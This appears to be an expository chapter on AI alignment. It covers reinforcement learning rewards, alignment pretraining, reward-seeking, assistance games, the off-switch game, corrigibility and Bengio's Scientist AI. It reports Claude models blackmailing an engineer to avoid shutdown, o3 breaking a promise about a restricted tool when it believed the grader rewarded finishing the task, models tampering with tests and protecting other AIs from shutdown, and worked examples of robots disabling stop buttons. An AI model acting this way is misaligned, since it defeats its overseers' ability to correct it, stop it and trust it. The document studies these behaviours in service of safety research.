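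The last ingredient needs no opinions at all. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a division of labor in which human feedback teaches models people's preferences, and *verifiable rewards* improve specific abilities such as mathematics and coding. In the procedure that the Oakland lecture sets out, the model makes 16 to 64 attempts at a problem, and a program gives each correct attempt 1 and each incorrect one 0. Training then reinforces each attempt in proportion to

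(r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four attempts is correct, it gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If every attempt fails, their scores all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much this matters by training small language models from scratch on a puzzle whose right answer they could calculate exactly. When the right action was rare, a training run either learned it everywhere or never learned it. They could predict which would happen from the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win at least once. When that number was about 35, a run had an even chance of learning the action. If the action wins in one attempt in 1,000 and each group has 16 attempts, only 1.6% of groups will contain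 a win, so a run needs about 2,200 groups for an even chance.

The checking program gives a score of 1 both to an honest solution and to one that tampers with the test undetected. The reward model and the constitution are supposed to encourage honesty, but the finished model has no equivalent of LeCun's cost module, where engineers could look up how much weight honesty has. They have to infer it from the model's behavior or from measurements of its internal activity.

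### Whether language models solved value specification

Deferring the question has had one clear success with language models. Anyone who wanted to write LeCun's drive toward human joy had to define joy for a machine that had not yet learned what people were. A language model has already been trained on millions of descriptions of joy, cruelty and broken promises by the time its developers begin to shape its conduct. They can then use a few hundred thousand comparisons to pick out concepts it has already learned, though that would be far too few to teach it those concepts.

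In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should change people's minds about how hard alignment is. He was criticizing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and whose researchers had often argued that human values are too complex for anyone to write down. Barnett acknowledged that they had never expected AI systems to be unable to understand those values, but he distinguished understanding from *value identification*. A machine that understood human values might still lie about them or stay silent, which would make its knowledge useless for specifying an objective. Value identification requires a function that people can use to evaluate how good an outcome is. Barnett thought that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because its answers about which outcomes were good were about as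 reliable as an ordinary person's.

Suppose the laboratory robot's planner describes each predicted outcome in English and has a language model rate it from 0 to 10. The model might give the careful plan a 9, the rushed plan a 3 and the no-stop plan a 1. It would probably also give a 1 to the plan that locks the staff out of the corridor, which an engineer had missed when adding penalties one at a time. Nobody has to anticipate each bad plan, because what the model has learned about acceptable behavior covers most of them.

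Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand people and that the difficulty was getting it to care. The robot shows the difference, since it acts on the ratings only because an engineer built its planner to maximize them. Barnett accepted that this was a separate problem and said he was uncertain how hard it was. His claim was about a different part of the work, picking something worth aiming at, which he thought people had expected to take much more effort.

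Other critics doubted that even this part was finished. A model that can say what to do when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire has shown good everyday judgment. But its ratings might not still track what people want after a powerful planner had searched for the highest-scoring outcome, because such a search tends to find a learned classifier's mistakes. One commenter thought the two sides also meant different things by "human values". If the phrase means what people say when asked, GPT-4 can report it, but if it means what they would conclude after long reflection under ideal conditions, GPT-4 may be little better than they are at describing it.

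Barnett seems right that specifying values for ordinary decisions turned out easier than many people expected. For a robot comparing three plans, a language model's ratings would probably be good enough. The older worry was about machines that search through millions of plans, including ones no human has thought of. GPT-4's answers to familiar questions are only weak evidence of how well it would rate plans like those.

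### Imitation and reinforcement

Language models can describe good conduct, and they usually behave fairly well themselves. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones.

Byrnes attributes the good behavior to imitation, because models pick up the habits in human text during pretraining. He expects this benefit to fade as companies shift effort to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, whether or not a decent person would do it. On this view, the good conduct of today's models is weak evidence of how a later system would behave if it learned most of its skills from rewards.

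*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* makes a similar argument about a model's persona, the character it plays when it talks to people. If a model reasons about as well as someone with an IQ of 160 does in writing, some of its attempts at a problem will happen to be at the level of an IQ of 200 and others at only 120, and training on checkable answers will favor the cleverest. The post argues that after an enormous amount of this training, there is no reason to expect Claude to resemble a person who has the same quirks but learned as humans do.

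One objection is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior the model already produces, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found in their puzzle. If pretraining makes humanlike approaches common and strange ones very rare, the strange ones may never be rewarded often enough to become common. This slows the process Byrnes describes but doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't protect against humanlike vices such as cheating on tests, which a pretrained model already knows how to do because people write about it.

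There is also some evidence that this training changes less inside a model than its effect on test scores suggests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked a model's internal representations during training on mathematics. These shifted mostly in the late layers, close to the output, and the main effect was that the model produced a few formatting tokens more often, such as breaks between steps and markers around the final answer. Its representations of the problems' content changed little. But solving mathematics problems gives a model few opportunities to deceive anyone, so a long training run as an agent, with tools and deadlines, could affect it very differently.

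Perhaps the most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can also reward good conduct. Companies already use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests, so what the rewards are for may matter more than how much of the training uses them. Byrnes could answer that a grader can only reward conduct that looks good to it. Measuring the same model at several points in a long training run would help settle this, and researchers did so in 2026.

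### Teaching values during pretraining

If habits learned in pretraining last, developers might do better to teach good ones from the start. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this with small models of about 120 million parameters, aiming to reduce toxic language, private information and badly formatted code in their output. In their most successful method, a program scored each piece of training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned from all the text, and the researchers later prompted it with the "good" marker to get good text. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same kind of feedback, which first teaches a model bad habits and then tries to remove them.

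Tice and colleagues tested whether a model trained on text about badly behaved AI systems comes to behave badly itself, which is closer to a test of whether a model chooses good aims than checking whether it avoids swear words. They pretrained four versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the third and fourth, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to the ordinary text, in the form of news articles, research papers, stories and lectures. The added documents showed AI systems behaving badly for the third version and behaving well in difficult situations for the fourth.

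They then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The figures show how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

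| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | **9%** | **6%** |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. After the same later training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its average score on seven tests of ability was at most 4 percentage points below the ordinary model's.

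These results support only a weak case against deferral. Most of the benefit also appeared when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining, so the model could learn most of what it knew about the world first. The comparison with later training also doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, more than all the example conversations combined, and they dealt with deception and power-seeking, whereas the safety examples in the later training mostly dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests. A fairer test would give the same documents, in the same quantity, to a model that had already been through the later stages.

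In one result, however, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary model after the later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. If that is right, removing every villain from the training text could make the later training harder.

The questions also measure only what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, since the model picks one of two written options. The model may act differently when it is running programs and sending emails.

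*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to teach values before the final stages. The researchers first trained models on documents that discussed a written specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behavior. Models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. An example of a polite refusal doesn't show the reason for refusing, and the earlier documents seem to supply one. More generally, the values a model already has can influence how it responds to later training.

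### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic had a practical motive for this kind of research, because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the cause was mostly a gap in the safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test put the model in charge of an email account. Without safety training for this situation, the model seems to have treated it as the opening of a dramatic story and done what AIs in such stories do. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

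Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with Anthropic's reward model worked even less well, because that model was also inaccurate at scoring conduct in such situations. When the assistant in the examples both made the right choice and discussed its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, totaling 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

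Kutasov and colleagues then got the same result from only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the *user* faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice. These conversations did not resemble the test, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to pass it. A model wrote the advice and then rewrote it to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The result therefore depended heavily on the written principles, although people never applied them to the individual cases.

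Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved admirably, before the conversational training. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments. Some of the stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a hard conversation. The researchers are unsure whether such details matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

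Kutasov and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model, and the three that had been trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. This counts against the simplest form of Byrnes's forecast. But his forecast concerns rewards for getting things done, and this experiment rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

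They report another sign that the lesson was incomplete. The trained model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, which never used blackmail in these tests.

*Claude is now alignment pretrained* welcomes Anthropic's use of good examples early in training and describes it as consistent with the academic research. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether the model learned the values themselves or something that only correlated with them in training, as running to the right correlated with getting the coin in CoinRun.

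Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey, at the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He added that Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

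The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and found that most of the obvious ones carried over badly to new situations, though a few carried over well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. A developer without a good test that differed from the training material could easily have released a model trained with the worse method and thought the training had worked.

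### Models that side with the grader

A model that behaves well in training might be trying to do what its developers want, or it might be trying to get a high score from the *grader*, the program or model that evaluates its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model act the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

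Their method changes those beliefs. They make two copies of a model and train each on a set of invented articles and textbooks. The first copy might learn that graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python while users prefer another, and the second copy learns the reverse. Then both write code. For a feature f, such as the first way of writing a loop,

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the grader wants the opposite)

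In both cases the other party, such as the user, wants whatever the grader doesn't. A model that ignored both parties' wishes would have a gap of zero, and one that favored users would have a negative gap. The researchers could have stated the grader's wishes in the prompt, but models often recognize such statements as signs of a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a long reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either against an invented European law. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

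In a more worrying test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the later version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. The 9% is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

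Sometimes the model gives its reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a user who asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader wanted even numbers, and the model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, and a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down.

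They checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether they had trained a model to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

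These results don't show how OpenAI's released models behave, because those models also go through safety training. The effect may not occur in every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its training on checkable answers, and found no such effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo may have had too little of this training for the effect to appear. But the result suggests that training on checkable answers does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

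### Why reward-seeking might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, gives a mathematical framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It separates the pressures that training puts on a trait so that researchers can measure each one. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as trying to work out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier piece, reached a similar hypothesis using a toy model, in which even a very rare tendency to seek reward could become dominant if the training was varied enough.

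A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has a useful habit for each kind of task, and each habit starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking. Each training batch makes whichever behaviors succeeded in it 2% more common relative to everything else. If 500 batches all contain one kind of task, that task's habit and reward-seeking both grow by a factor of about 20,000, so the habit stays 100 times as common. If the batches are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each habit grows by a factor of only 2.7. Reward-seeking still grows by a factor of about 20,000, because it succeeds in every batch, and ends up about 74 times as common as any of the habits.

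Developers already use this sort of reasoning on a smaller scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using two numbers to predict which behaviors will become more common during reinforcement learning: how common each behavior is beforehand, and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Beam's developers used these predictions to suppress unwanted formatting and heavily templated answers. A tendency to please the grader would be much harder to count, because it usually looks like good work.

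The calculation leaves out an important competing strategy, which is trying to do what the developers intended. This strategy also works on every kind of task, and it earns the same reward as pleasing the grader whenever the grader is right. If the grader were always right, neither strategy would gain on the other, and whichever was more common at the start would remain so. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by researchers at Geodesic, the group behind the alignment pretraining experiments, focuses on this starting point and describes a pattern in which strategies that are more common at the start become even more common.

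Real graders make mistakes. Suppose good intentions start out 100 times as common as reward-seeking, and in one batch in ten the grader rewards something the developers didn't want, so that only reward-seeking grows. Good intentions are still 37 times as common after 500 batches, but the two are equally common after about 2,300, and reward-seeking is 200 times as common after 5,000. Better pretraining that made the initial lead ten times as large would keep good intentions ahead for about 3,500 batches, while halving the grader's error rate instead would keep them ahead for about 4,600.

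## Designs that leave the objective uncertain or do without one

Some researchers deliberately leave the objective open because they expect any objective they wrote to be wrong. Simply omitting it would leave a system like MuZero with its reward fixed at zero. Their designs instead specify how the machine should behave while the objective is uncertain, for example by learning what people want or letting people correct it. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a more radical design, meant to have no goals at all.

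*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for distrusting a finished objective. Under certain conditions, almost any objective defined by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough, and specifying a safe one would take a prohibitive amount of information. Limiting the agent's abilities can prevent the catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. For example, cost B worked well for the laboratory robot as long as the planner was too weak to find the no-stop plan. Whether people could also prevent catastrophe by continually updating the objective is left to future work.

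### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the field made a mistake when it defined intelligent machines as ones that pursue a fixed objective. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and treat people's behavior as evidence about them.

The formal version is an *assistance game*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with more than one player, in which a human and an assistant work to optimize a shared reward function. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced such games in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues did so in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The reward is

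R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ. The robot has only a probability for each possible θ, which it updates whenever the human acts:

P(θ | a_H) is proportional to P(a_H | θ) · P(θ)

Suppose the laboratory robot assigns probability 0.6 to Speed and 0.4 to Care, and then sees a technician carry a flask slowly. If it assumes that people who mainly want speed walk slowly 20% of the time and people who mainly want care do so 80% of the time, the probability of Care rises to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. Dewey's value learner needed someone to supply a rule of evidence, and here the rule is P(a_H | θ), a model of how people with given preferences behave.

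The human is also a player, and may do better by teaching than by acting as she would alone. A technician who wants the robot to learn about breakages might carry a full tray past the worst corner while it watches, even though taking the elevator would be the quickest way to do her own work.

### The off-switch game

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell used a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering an action worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. The person knows what the action is worth and will veto it if it is bad.

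Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits, although nobody gave it a reward for obedience or a penalty for touching the switch. If U is the value of the action, the general formula is

gain from waiting = expected value of max(U, 0) − max(expected value of U, 0)

The gain is never negative, and it is zero if the robot already knows whether the action is good. A robot certain of its objective would therefore have no reason to leave the switch alone.

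This calculation assumes the person is always right. If the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10ε. Waiting is better only if the robot's probability that the action is bad, 1 − p, is greater than the person's probability of error, ε.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, person never wrong | Wait, person wrong 5% of the time | Wait, person wrong 20% of the time |
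|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | **6** | **5.5** | **4** |
| 90% | 8 | **9** | **8.5** | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | **9.9** | 9.4 | 7.9 |

The bold figures mark the cases in which the robot waits. If the person is wrong 20% of the time, a robot that is 90% confident does better by acting without permission. Sometimes people want this. A self-driving car, for example, probably shouldn't obey a toddler who tells it to stop on a railway crossing.

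### When the robot is wrong about people

The robot's confidence may be mistaken. Suppose it is 99% sure that a harmful action is good, and the person is wrong only 5% of the time. The robot will then ignore a veto that was very likely to be correct. Ryan Carey made this objection in 2017, with examples in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removed the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

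Such errors are easy to make. If the list of possible preferences contains Speed and Care but not Quiet, and the staff walk slowly because footsteps disturb a sensitive instrument, the robot will take every slow walk as evidence for Care. More observation will make it more confident in the wrong answer, because it cannot learn a preference that is missing from the list.

The model of human behavior can fail too. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behavior alone does not determine what someone wants, because any behavior fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes. A person who loses at chess may have tried to win and failed, or tried to lose and succeeded. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right combination. The robot needs assumptions about how people go wrong, and it cannot learn all of them by observing behavior.

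Yudkowsky calls another objection the problem of *fully updated deference*. The robot in the off-switch game defers because the person's decision gives it information about what the person wants. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people, their decisions give it no new information, and it has no reason to defer. This does little harm if the robot has learned their preferences correctly, but the main purpose of an off switch is to stop a robot that has learned them wrongly and doesn't know it.

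Designers can delay that point by starting the robot with a broad range of possible preferences and allowing for preferences that change, but the robot will then ask more questions. The off-switch game therefore gives good reason to expect cooperation from a machine that is uncertain about human preferences, but less reason to expect it from a very capable machine that has watched people for years. People would have the most trouble stopping the second kind of machine by force.

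### Making the games larger

*AssistanceZero* describes earlier work on assistance games as limited to small grid worlds, with about ten or fewer possible settings of the reward and goals such as collecting lemons. It applies assistance games to a Minecraft-based environment in which an assistant helps a person build a structure without being told what the structure is. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant plans much as AlphaZero does, using a network that predicts the person's actions and the likely reward.

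This removes one practical objection, that the calculations would never work outside toy problems. It does little about wrong priors, because the designers know what kinds of structure people might want to build. Listing everything people might want from a hospital would be much harder.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. The person sees some hidden fact about the world, and the assistant sees only what the person does. The paper's algorithms run efficiently and guarantee the pair at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best joint policy would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall averages 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 per round over 100 million.

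They also proved that guaranteeing a fraction above 63% is computationally intractable. An assistant can therefore fall short because the problem is too hard to compute, even if its designers made no mistake about what people might want. The 63% guarantee also depends on the human following one of the two algorithms. Laboratory staff won't do that, and a guarantee that covered ordinary, inconsistent people would be more useful.

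Someone still has to specify the range of possible preferences, the model of behavior, and whose behavior counts. The last choice is trivial with one user. But if the manager wants speed and the technicians want care, the robot needs a rule for weighing their preferences, and the mathematics of a shared reward doesn't provide one.

### Specifying a procedure instead of an answer

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, it should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agree. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named the general strategy *indirect normativity*. Designers specify a process for finding the right standard and leave most of the work to the machine, which may reason better than they do.

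The laboratory manager might want speed only because she thinks flasks cost $2. If they actually cost $400 and she would choose care if she knew, then the extrapolated manager agrees with the technicians, and the robot can work carefully without anyone changing its objective. An assistance-game robot that modeled her as fully informed would have assumed her orders already accounted for the real price and followed them.

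Extrapolation might not always produce agreement. If the manager earns a bonus for each delivery and the technicians have to clean up the glass, they may disagree even when they know all the facts. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to act less where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, but somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough, whose wishes to include, and which changes count as becoming wiser rather than becoming someone else. Making the manager more patient might lead to a different answer than making her more ambitious.

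Bostrom considered instead telling the machine to do whatever is morally right. This avoids choosing whose wishes to extrapolate, but it assumes there are moral facts and that people would be willing to live with them. In 2012 Paul Christiano tried to make the indirect approach mathematically precise. He defined an agent's utility function as whatever a simulated person would eventually write down, given almost unlimited time and computing power to think. Nobody could run this simulation, so the agent would have to reason about its likely result.

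Indirect specification makes the objective shorter and allows its authors' factual mistakes to be corrected, but it also makes the objective very hard to check. An engineer can see whether a robot broke a flask, but cannot observe what a wiser version of the manager would have said.

### Accepting correction

A machine is *corrigible* if it lets its makers correct it. In 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong set out what corrigibility would require. The machine should tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down, avoid manipulating or deceiving them, repair or report any broken safety measures, and ensure that any machine it builds does the same. Unlike deference in the off-switch game, corrigibility should hold even when the machine is confident that its makers are wrong.

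It is hard to write a utility function that makes a robot neither resist shutdown nor seek it. Suppose a full day of deliveries is worth 10 to a laboratory robot, being shut down is worth 1, and the staff have a 30% chance of pressing the stop button. Disabling the button raises the robot's expected utility by 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 2.7. If the engineers raise the value of shutdown to 12, the robot gains by making the staff press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

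Armstrong's proposal, called *utility indifference*, adds a correction that gives shutdown the same utility the robot would otherwise have expected, in this case 10. The robot then gains nothing by preventing or causing shutdown, but it also gains nothing from having a working button. If repairing a broken button lowers its utility by 0.01, it leaves the button broken, and it has no reason to put a button on another robot it designs. Soares and his co-authors concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

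The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since suggested dropping completeness, one of the five conditions that Bowling and colleagues found a goal must meet before a single reward can express it. His agent has preferences among plans that last equally long but none between a longer plan and a shorter one, so it won't sacrifice anything to delay or hasten shutdown. He and his colleagues trained small agents in grid worlds to behave roughly like this. The approach is promising because it removes the motive for resisting shutdown instead of penalizing resistance, though a grid world offers few subtle ways to resist.

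A corrigible machine still needs an objective to act on between corrections, though corrigibility makes a mediocre objective more tolerable. The machine's designers would also have to specify who may correct it and what counts as manipulation. Manipulation is especially hard to define because an honest warning and a manipulative one can use the same words.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want to avoid these problems by building *Scientist AI*, a system that predicts without trying to achieve anything. Its world model would generate theories to explain data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the range of things a system can do. They want Scientist AI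 to be highly intelligent, with as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible.

Hawkins's goal-free map rests on a similar separation between knowing and wanting. Bengio differs in thinking that models can acquire goals by accident during training. He argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that this happens both through reinforcement learning and through imitating people. His evidence for imitation's effect is that models have protected other AIs from being shut down, against instructions. Doing so wouldn't obviously help a model earn rewards, but people do protect others like themselves.

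### What the predictor learns from

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the training in more detail. The predictor, Q, estimates whether a statement y is true in a context x. Its target is

P(y | x, D)

which is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to y after starting from fixed prior beliefs and learning from the dataset D. The training objective measures how far Q is from this target and is lowest when they match. It is therefore an objective that ranks predictions by how well they explain the data, and does not rank states of the world.

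A first step, called *contextualization*, records most text as the fact that somebody said something and treats only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as direct observations. The predictor must consider the truth of a claim as one possible explanation for why someone made it. If someone wrote that the Earth is flat, it must estimate the probability that the Earth is flat, along with the probability of other explanations, such as that the writer belongs to a group with false beliefs.

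For example, suppose a manufacturer's brochure says that a flask won't crack when heated. If manufacturers say this 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, a reasoner who thought the claim 50% likely should raise that only to 54%. A technician then writes that hers cracked. If she would write that 2% of the time when the claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false, the probability falls to about 5%. A network trained to imitate text could learn to continue either document convincingly without settling on whether the claim is true.

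The other requirement is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens because of its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and engineers must not choose between versions of it by how accurate each version's forecasts were after release. They can add later events to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

Suppose that predicting a 90% chance of a bank's failure would make customers withdraw their money and cause it to fail, while predicting 5% would leave it standing. Either forecast could look accurate afterwards. Training on results would reward the predictor equally for causing the failure and for preventing it, and might teach it to prefer whichever outcome was easier to bring about. Under consequence invariance, the predictor gets no credit for bringing about either outcome.

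But the system still has to report a number. Bengio and colleagues assign the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit. In their 2025 proposal, they also suggested asking what would happen in a world where the forecast had no effect. Both approaches are reasonable, but they leave people to make a value judgment outside the predictor. The predictor can record that someone called torture wrong and estimate how many people agree, but its designers don't guarantee that it would discover moral truths.

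### A check on other agents

The first intended use is as a *guardrail*, a filter that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and treats such a predictor as one layer of a wider system of checks. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without the action and blocks anything that raises them by more than a threshold, α:

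ln[p(act) / (1 − p(act))] − ln[p(abstain) / (1 − p(abstain))] > α

Suppose someone has a 0.1% chance of being hurt in the corridor if the laboratory robot stays where it is, and the engineers set α to 1.

| Plan | Chance of arriving on time | Chance that someone is hurt | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.15% | 0.41 | Allow |
| Rushed | 95% | 0.5% | 1.61 | Block |
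| No-stop | 99% | 1% | 2.31 | Block |

A planner that cared only about arriving on time would choose the no-stop plan, but the guardrail would block that plan, leaving the careful one. The engineers don't need a formula for harm, because they can ask the predictor about it in English. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it is essentially impossible to define harm formally where people and society are involved. If a question about harm has several reasonable interpretations, he expects the predictor to give a less certain answer, which makes the guardrail more likely to block the action.

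The engineers still have to decide which harms to ask about and how much risk to accept. If they ask only about injuries, the guardrail will allow a plan that locks the staff out of the corridor without hurting anyone. The formula also measures proportional changes in risk, so an increase from one in a million to five in a million gives the same 1.61 as the rushed plan. The engineers might want a different threshold for very rare accidents than for common ones.

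### How strong the safety argument is

A network might learn hidden goals even if nothing in its training rewards them. Bengio and colleagues answer this with a bound on the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of performance on the training objective, among the predictors that random initialization could produce. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

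They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers. Suppose a harmful plan needs the guardrail to miss 100 separate dangers, and it misses each by chance 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, it misses all 100 with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. They expect C to be modest because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences.

The size of C seems much more doubtful than the theorem. Training is supposed to change a network enormously, since a random network can't predict anything. A change that large could make some unwanted traits more common by accident. Consequence invariance removes the obvious pressure toward harmful goals but doesn't quantify what is left. Errors can also have a common cause. If all 100 answers depend on one false belief about a chemical, and the predictor has a 1% chance of holding it, the chance of missing everything is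 1% rather than 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to hidden goals in a single predictor, measured against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several predictors working together or agents built on top of one. They also acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in the statements it gives as explanations. Within these limits the argument is serious, and it shows what experiments would have to measure.

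### What LawZero has produced

Bengio's Montreal nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) presents the safety argument to the public and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The argument only lists requirements for contextualization, the step that sorts claims from observations, so that step still needs a working algorithm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a long-term plan to train the system from scratch, possibly with generative flow networks, which sample theories in proportion to their probability.

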